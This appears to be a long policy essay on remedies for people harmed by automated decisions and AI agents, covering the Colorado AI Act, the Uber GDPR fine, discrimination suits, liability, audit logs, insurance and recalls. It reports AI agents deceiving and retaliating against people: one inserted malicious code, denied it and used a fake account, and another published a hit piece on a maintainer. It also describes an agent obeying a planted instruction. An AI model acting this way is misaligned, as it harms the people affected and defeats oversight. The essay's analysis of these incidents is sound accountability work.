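When a law relies on one public enforcer, that enforcer's budget limits how many cases it can pursue. For the Act's first fiscal year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190, assuming that it would need an additional 0.4 of an employee. If a full-time employee works 1,500 hours a year, that is 600 hours. If the department received 10,000 complaints, the new employee would have 3.6 minutes for each. Other staff can help, but the department will still have to choose cases that affect many people, and is unlikely to take up a single wrong refusal.

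The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation under Colorado's general consumer protection law, and can ask a court to order compensation. Until 2030, though, a deployer usually gets 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue. The Act does not define a cure. If a lender has ignored 5,000 requests for human review and cures this by answering only new requests, the 5,000 people still don't get a review. The attorney general should accept a cure only if the lender also reviews their cases. Deployers that violate the Act knowingly or repeatedly have no right to a cure period, which should discourage them from relying on the 60 days to avoid penalties.

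### The Uber fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, filed a complaint with CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes what followed. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. In August 2026, six years after the complaint, it fined Uber another €824,990,000 over automated decisions.

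The authority found that software, without any human involvement, had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine was the second-largest under the GDPR so far. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers had suddenly lost their income.

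Uber said it would appeal. It denies that software ever made permanent deactivation decisions by itself, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already rejected a similar defence in 2023, calling Uber's human involvement in other drivers' cases little more than symbolic. Uber also says its fraud suspensions were usually brief and considers the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one reason for deactivation, while the case covers 2018 to 2022 and includes fraud suspensions, so many more drivers may have been affected.

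The fine would far exceed drivers' losses even if many more drivers were affected. If 10,000 drivers had each lost €2,100, or three weeks' income at €700 a week, the total would be €21 million, about 2.5% of the fine. The authority based the fine on a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, not on drivers' losses. This can make sense as a deterrent. If a company saves €4 million by leaving out human review, and the regulator catches one such company in fifty, the fine has to exceed €200 million to make breaking the law unprofitable.

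But no part of the fine goes to the drivers. Under the GDPR, an authority can order a company to change what it does or to comply with a person's request, but it cannot award damages. A driver who lost his income in 2019 has to bring a separate claim. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. The drivers can cite the authority's findings, unless Uber gets them overturned, but they still have to prove losses that go back as far as eight years.

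Regulators can design penalties so that the money reaches victims. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau puts the penalties it collects into a fund that compensates people who cannot get full payment from the company that harmed them. A European authority could reduce a fine by the amount the company had paid the people affected. Under that approach, if Uber had paid 10,000 drivers €2,100 each, the government would have received €21 million less and the drivers would not have needed a second lawsuit.

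### Claiming damages in Europe

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial and other harm. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that claimants must show that a violation harmed them, but that the harm does not have to be serious. Awards can be small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for a Facebook user who had lost control of personal data in a leak. Someone wrongly refused a mortgage may have lost far more, but to recover that loss she has to prove that she would otherwise have got the mortgage.

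A €100 claim is too small to interest a lawyer on its own, even if it is strong, but 20,000 such claims are worth €2 million together. Since 2023, the EU has required member states to let approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including over GDPR violations. Self-employed drivers are not consumers when they work, so their case will depend on national law. Dutch law has allowed an organisation to claim damages for a whole class since 2020. People in the Netherlands are normally included unless they opt out, but people abroad, such as the French drivers who started the Uber case, usually have to opt in.

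British courts make group claims harder. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a consumer campaigner sought the same sum for each of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked. The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim because each user would have had to prove individual harm. That requirement made the case unworkable because each claim was small, but it would matter less after a fault like Robodebt, where the deployer's records showed what it had taken from each person.

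### Workday and SafeRent

Private lawsuits play a larger part in the United States, mostly under discrimination law. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. In 2024 a federal court in California let him sue Workday itself, reasoning that it might have acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period.

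The court had not yet decided whether the software discriminates. If the applicants win, once again only people who hear about the case and join it will share in the result. Still, a single applicant could hardly have shown a pattern across hundreds of employers, and one case against the developer could change the software for all those employers.

Mary Louis had a housing voucher that would have paid much of her rent, and a long record of paying on time. A property company still turned her down because of a low score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening firm, and told her it did not accept appeals. She and others sued in 2022, arguing that the score relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers, which hurt Black and Hispanic applicants in particular. Correcting her credit file would not have helped, since the alleged fault was in the formula.

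SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. Roughly half was for tenants in Massachusetts and the rest for legal fees and costs. SafeRent also agreed to stop scoring voucher holders anywhere in the country for five years unless outside experts had validated the score. This restriction probably helped far more people than the money did.

Colorado's new Act leaves such discrimination suits in place but requires courts to divide the fault between developer and deployer. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. These rules should reduce the kind of argument over responsibility that delayed Mobley's case, but dividing fault can also leave a victim with less than the court awarded. If a court awards her $100,000 and finds a bankrupt developer 60% at fault, she may collect only $40,000 from the deployer, unless other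 law makes the deployer liable for the whole sum.

Discrimination law does not help everybody, either. If a matching rule puts strangers' debts in the files of people of every race and age, those people have no discrimination claim. They may be able to sue a credit bureau under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but people harmed by an error in a lender's own formula might have no claim.

### Faulty software as a faulty product

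In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases courts could have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output, so the claimant would not have had to trace how the system worked. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

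The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants similar help with evidence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and harmed her, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult.

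However, the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data. It does not make developers pay for purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan, a stopped benefit or a lost job, or for discrimination or violations of privacy as such. Nearly all the people in the credit, welfare and moderation cases would therefore get nothing under it.

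If faulty software cut a disabled woman's home care and she fell while trying to get out of bed alone, she might still have a claim against the developer for her injuries. So might someone who developed a psychiatric illness because of a false debt. But the directive is aimed at companies that make or supply products commercially, so it may not apply to an agency that wrote its own debt software.

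### Choosing between public and private enforcement

A regulator can act when each person has lost too little to sue, and it can demand internal records before anyone has proved a case. But a regulator can also stop enforcing the law. When the CFPB's new leadership halted most of its work in 2025, consumers with a wrong credit report could still sue the bureaus, as Rebecca Sheppard did. Coloradans would have no such fallback under the new Act if their attorney general stopped enforcing it.

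The case against private suits is that they can produce penalties far out of proportion to the harm. Since 2008, Illinois has allowed people to sue over the misuse of fingerprints and other biometric data for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. In 2023, the state's highest court ruled that each scan counted as a separate violation. White Castle, a restaurant chain whose employees scanned their fingerprints at work, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 people, or about $1.8 million each. The next year, the legislature limited awards to one per person. But the same law led to a $650 million settlement with Facebook, from which about 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each, whereas drivers have received nothing from the fines in the Uber case.

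Colorado could avoid the Illinois problem with a narrow right to sue. The law might let people sue only if a deployer had failed to answer their request for correction or review within 60 days, and award each person a fixed $500. The lender that ignored 5,000 requests would owe up to $2.5 million, but nothing if it had answered them all in time. Few people would go to court alone for $500, so the law would also have to allow class actions or let the attorney general collect the money for everyone.

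## Remedies when AI agents act with little supervision

Most of the rights in the previous section apply to a single decision, such as a refused loan, but AI agents can do a lot of harm without making such a decision. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines AI agents as systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that have some autonomy and can use tools. An agent can send emails, move money and edit records, and it may take hundreds of these actions before anyone checks its work.

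Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to screen applicants, write to tenants and report unpaid rent to a credit bureau. A tenant pays her $1,200 rent on 1 March but leaves her flat number out of the payment reference, and the agent credits the money to her neighbour. On 6 March it adds a $60 late fee and sends her a reminder. She replies with a screenshot of the payment. The agent finds no matching entry for her flat and asks for a bank statement, which she sends a week later because she is working nights. By then the agent has reported the arrears. It has also reported the debt under a former flatmate's name, because her application papers included an old lease with another landlord that listed him as joint tenant. In May she applies for a cheaper flat. The new landlord's agent ranks forty applicants, and the arrears move her from first to nineteenth. The flat goes to somebody else.

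It is hard to say what she should appeal. The company would probably refund the $60 if she insisted. The report to the bureau caused most of the harm, but she didn't know about it while she was arguing about the fee. If she disputes the report now, the bureau will ask the property company to verify the debt, and the agent will answer from the ledger that contains the mistake. She could ask the second landlord for a human review, but the reviewer can't give her the flat because somebody else has moved in.

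The former flatmate has never dealt with the property company, which has no address for him. He will probably learn of the debt when a lender refuses him. To trace the debt, he may have to contact the bureau, the property company, the firm that sold it the agent and the developer of the underlying model, each of which may hold only part of the record.

### What complaints can reveal

A regulator could wait for complaints and investigate when enough arrive. Suppose each wronged person has a 1% chance of complaining, independently of the others. If a fault wrongs n people, the chance that nobody complains is 0.99ⁿ.

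| People hit | Expected complaints | Chance of no complaint | Chance of no complaint if 10% complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 3 | 5% | Almost zero |
| 10,000 | 100 | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Complaints will therefore reveal a fault that overcharges 10,000 tenants by $5, but will probably not reveal one that puts 50 families out of their homes. Even if one of the 50 families complains, a single complaint rarely starts an investigation. If the regulator waits for five complaints before investigating, the chance that it looks into this fault is about 1 in 7,000.

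This argument assumes that people complain as rarely about an eviction as about $5, which seems too pessimistic. In Michigan, where the agency accused people of fraud and often demanded thousands of dollars, people appealed about 7.3% of the cases. At that rate, a fault affecting 50 people would go unreported only about 2% of the time. The argument is much stronger for harm that people cannot see or trace to an agent. For example, the former flatmate would almost certainly not complain to the property company, however badly the false debt hurt him.

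The deployer or regulator may also ignore the complaints it gets, as the Australian government did with the tribunal rulings on Robodebt. American state insurance departments received 259,345 official complaints in 2021 and completed 1,474 examinations of insurers' conduct, according to *NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints* (2023). That is one examination for every 176 complaints, which suggests that a lone complaint about a rare fault is unlikely to lead to an examination. The ratio doesn't show how many valid complaints the departments neglected, because one examination can deal with many complaints and many complaints have no merit.

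Random audits can miss rare faults. If an agent takes a million actions a month and 50 of them are false arrears reports, a random sample of 1,000 actions has only about a 5% chance of including one. But if the agent files 2,000 arrears reports a month, including those 50, a random sample of 200 reports has a more than 99% chance of including a false one. An auditor should therefore concentrate on the kinds of action that can do serious harm and pay less attention to routine reminders.

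### What two outsiders were told

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave AI agents a hacking exercise and access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into myNetwork, an open-source network-scanning program.

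Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware and posted a public warning. The agent replied that the code was harmless. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer, to support that claim. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", as Carrier Management (2026) reports. He maintained his warning, and the program's developer rejected the code.

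AISI's security team found the problem when software flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Demir's warning did not alert AISI because he did not know that a government laboratory was involved. He could only warn the developer, and the agent was there to argue with him. People who complain about an agent may increasingly have to win an argument with it first.

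AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It later told Demir what he had been dealing with and contacted the developer and the other people affected, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The published accounts mention no offer of compensation. Demir had lost little more than time, so an explanation may have been enough. But AISI had records of what its agents had done and was willing to publish them.

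Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used charting program Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun in February 2026. The agent responded by publishing a long attack on his character. As he describes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, its operator later came forward anonymously, denied having ordered or read the attack, and called the project a social experiment. The agent had posted an apology but left the attack online, and the operator had kept the agent running for six more days. Shambaugh found the operator's own apology half-hearted. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He mentions no offer of compensation, and he would have to identify the operator before he could sue. The AI Incident Database still lists the deployer as unknown.

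### Logs that an outsider can use

Shambaugh tried to work out from public traces whether the agent had acted alone. He estimated a 75% chance that it had, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. A log of the operator's instructions could have settled the question, but he had no right to see one.

A log that only the deployer controls is weak evidence, because the deployer or the agent may change it. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose a way to detect such changes. The company that provides the agent makes a precise promise, for example that the agent will email only people on a certain list, and deposits money to back it. Whenever the agent uses a tool, software adds the action to a record, calculates a short code from the whole record so far,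 signs the code and sends it to the user. If someone later alters an entry, the record will produce a different code from the one the user received.

A user who suspects that the provider broke a promise pays a bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. If it sends nothing, or the record doesn't match the codes, the user wins. If the verifier confirms a violation, the user gets a fixed payment from the deposit. A provider that doesn't respond loses money under this scheme, whereas social media platforms can often ignore an outside dispute body without penalty.

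In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the method detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When the researchers changed the agents to record permissions and other sensitive information in a standard format, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. If one run in a hundred contains a violation and somebody applies the method to every run, it would produce about ten false alarms for each violation it caught with the original agents. The bond should discourage people from claiming over every run, but a person should still check a large claim before anyone pays it.

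The scheme would not have helped in the tenant's case. Suppose the provider had promised that the agent would report a debt only if the ledger showed one. The ledger did show one, so the report would not have broken the promise. The former flatmate couldn't even file a claim, because only people registered for a session with the agent can do that.

Outsiders need a simpler right, which is to see the log entries about themselves. The deployer can remove private information, such as a neighbour's bank details, before sending the entries. To make a request, a person has to know whose agent it was, so every message and report from an agent should carry the deployer's name and a case number. This would cost very little, but it would not expose operators who deliberately hide, and some people have good reasons to stay anonymous online. A platform could ask operators to prove their identity privately,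 and then disclose it only to someone with a well-founded claim.

### Who pays when an agent does harm

The simplest rule is that whoever runs an agent pays for the harm it does. *The Agent Economy* (2026) calls this sponsor liability and objects that sponsors would keep tight control of their agents to avoid paying, but for the tenant that control would be the main benefit. It is also getting harder to believe an operator who argues that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that published incidents now show agents exceeding their instructions and doing things nobody could undo, so a deployer ought to know about the risk.

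Deployers may struggle to recover the compensation they pay from their suppliers. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit liability, with some exceptions, to twelve months of fees. If a property company pays a supplier $30,000 a year on such terms and a fault costs 2,000 tenants $1,500 each, the company owes the tenants $3 million but can recover only 1% of that from the supplier. The tenants should still be able to claim from the property company, because they can find it. But a small company might go bankrupt before paying them all.

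Compulsory insurance would protect them against that. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insured companies may become careless unless liability depends on their safeguards, and suggests lower premiums for safer systems. Insurers also need to know how often agents cause losses and how large those losses are. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) observes that most proposals leave this out, and tries to estimate losses by examining how agents behave.

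Shared faults make the insurer's calculation much harder. Suppose 1,000 landlords each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If their risks are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than twenty. If they all use the same agent and the claims come from the same fault, the insurer may see none for decades and then 1,000 at once, for a total of $1 billion. Insurers will probably exclude such losses or want the government to cover the worst of them.

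Insurance doesn't help someone in Shambaugh's position, who can't identify the operator. Many countries have a fund for people hit by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A similar fund for people harmed by agents could be financed by a levy on the companies that sell agents, though careful companies would object that they were paying for careless ones. The fund would also need a rule for which harms it covers. If it paid only when an agent had acted without instructions, Shambaugh would have to prove something he considered only 75% likely. It would be better to pay whenever an agent did the harm, with or without instructions, and then try to recover the money from the operator.

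### Delaying actions that nobody can undo

The property company can reverse the late fee in a second, but it can't give the tenant the flat she lost. So the agent needs most supervision before it does something irreversible. It could, for example, tell the tenant about the arrears and wait fourteen days before reporting them. Suppose 2% of such reports are wrong, each wrong one costs a tenant $1,500, and half of those tenants object in time. Waiting then prevents:

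0.02 × 0.5 × $1,500 = $15 of harm per report

Other landlords would learn of real debts two weeks later, which should usually cost them less than that. But the delay protects only people who get the warning. The agent had no address for the former flatmate, so it should not have reported him without a person's approval.

Many companies already limit what an agent can do by the amount of money involved, but these limits can miss serious harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers a complaint-handling agent that follows an instruction planted in its input, refunding a person who is owed nothing and closing a file that should have stayed open. A spending limit could stop a large refund, but it would not apply to closing a file, which costs the company nothing. Yet the person whose complaint was wrongly closed may be worse off than the company that lost a refund.

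Requiring approval for more actions soon leaves reviewers too little time for each one. An employee who has to approve 500 actions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 54 seconds for each. Deployers should require approval only for the few actions that could do lasting damage, such as accusing someone of fraud, and let an agent send rent reminders by itself.

### Recalls and incident reports

Driverless cars are a good model for correcting a fault in many agents at once. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart as a tow truck pulled it backwards, because their software misjudged how the pickup would move. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by mid-January without having to bring any car into a garage, and it formally recalled the software on 444 cars in February. The second collision also shows how quickly identical agents can repeat a mistake,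 since it happened before anyone could have learned from the first.

A recall depends on honest reports. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a crash. But it had left the dragging out of its first report to the federal road safety agency, and it later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. The recall protected other pedestrians but did not compensate the injured woman, who reached a separate settlement with Cruise.

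Someone also has to check whether the fix works. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded at least five violations after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district's buses carry cameras, so it didn't have to wait for a parent to complain.

The tenant agent's supplier would recall it by stopping the faulty version at every property company and sending out a corrected one. That would leave the false arrears in the credit bureau's files, so the supplier should also help each company list what the faulty version did. The company can then withdraw the reports and tell everyone who received them. If an agent also handles urgent repairs, companies need staff who can take over when it is stopped. A recall would not reach some agents at all. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun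 switched among models from several providers, so no provider could see everything the agent was doing.

Public incident records help researchers notice patterns, but they need checking too. The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes the AI in Demir's case as developed by a British government lab, but Anthropic had developed the model and the lab was testing it. A victim who relied on the summary could complain to the wrong organisation.

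### When AI writes the appeal

During the AISI tests, GitHub suspended an account that an agent had created, and the agent appealed. People are also using AI to write appeals. A columnist in Computer Weekly estimated that an agent could research and submit an appeal over a council tax band for about 12p.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in US consumer finance complaints by late 2024. A study by Shin and Kim, summarised in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), used a different detector on more than 820,000 complaints and put the share of AI-assisted complaints at about 5%. The true share is uncertain, and both figures are now old. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service recently found signs of heavy AI use in up to a third of a small sample of replies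 to its initial assessments, according to *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026).

Some evidence suggests that the tools help people win. Shin and Kim found that AI-assisted complaints were more likely to get relief from the company, and they ran two experiments to check that the writing itself made a difference. Courts may be harder to persuade. Some German social courts, which hear benefit cases, blame AI for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants there had become more likely to succeed. A company may settle with someone who sounds likely to cause trouble, but a judge has to decide whether the claimant is entitled to the benefit.

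At the ombudsman, Harris sees AI help some people with language difficulties or other vulnerabilities explain what happened to them. But it also invents laws and past decisions, which caseworkers then have to check. In the most extreme cases, paid representatives have answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages.

Nobody has measured how much of the recent growth in cases comes from AI. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand for public services that officials or other credible sources attributed to AI, but they draw no causal conclusions. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman in the first half of 2026 were more than 50% above the same period of 2024, though a new law on renters' rights contributed to the rise. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026)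 reports that applications for judicial review in England and Wales are on course to rise 36% in 2026. The judge in charge of the court that hears them suspects AI, which is reasonable but unconfirmed.

Suppose a deployer makes a million adverse decisions a year, each review takes 40 minutes and costs $40, and AI tools raise the appeal rate from 1% to 10%. Half of the original appellants were right, but only 30% of the new, larger group are.

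| | 1% appeal | 10% appeal, same staff | 10% appeal, ten times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals from wrongly treated people | 5,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Appeals reviewed that year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| People who get a remedy that year | 5,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost of review | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $4 million |

If the deployer hires no more reviewers, six times as many wronged people appeal but fewer of them get a remedy, and the backlog grows by 90,000 cases a year. If it expands from about five reviewers to 45, it helps another 25,000 people at $144 each, which is good value if the average mistake costs a person more than $144. If AI also makes each appeal take twice as long to read, the deployer would need about 90 reviewers, and the cost per person helped would roughly double.

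Review bodies can expand when they have to. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales received 29% more complaints in its latest year and closed 29% more. Employment tribunals have not kept up. Their backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Neither has faced anything close to a tenfold increase in cases.

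The fastest response to a flood of appeals is to make appealing harder again. Schmitz and colleagues expect fees and limits on submissions to work, but warn that these measures mostly deter people who are poor or struggle with computers. A limit on appeals per person also wouldn't prevent someone from sending a 200-page letter. Structured forms and identity checks would harm honest appellants less, but an agency may need years to build them, so it should start before the surge arrives.

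More appeals also make faults easier to find. If AI raises the share of wronged people who complain from 1% to 10%, the chance that a fault affecting 50 people goes unreported drops from 60% to 0.5%. A deployer can use software to group appeals by cause. If 20,000 out of 100,000 appeals concern the same matching rule, one look-back can replace 20,000 reviews. But somebody could use an agent to invent a pattern, for instance by sending fifty false complaints about a competitor, so regulators should verify a few complaints in a cluster before they order a recall.
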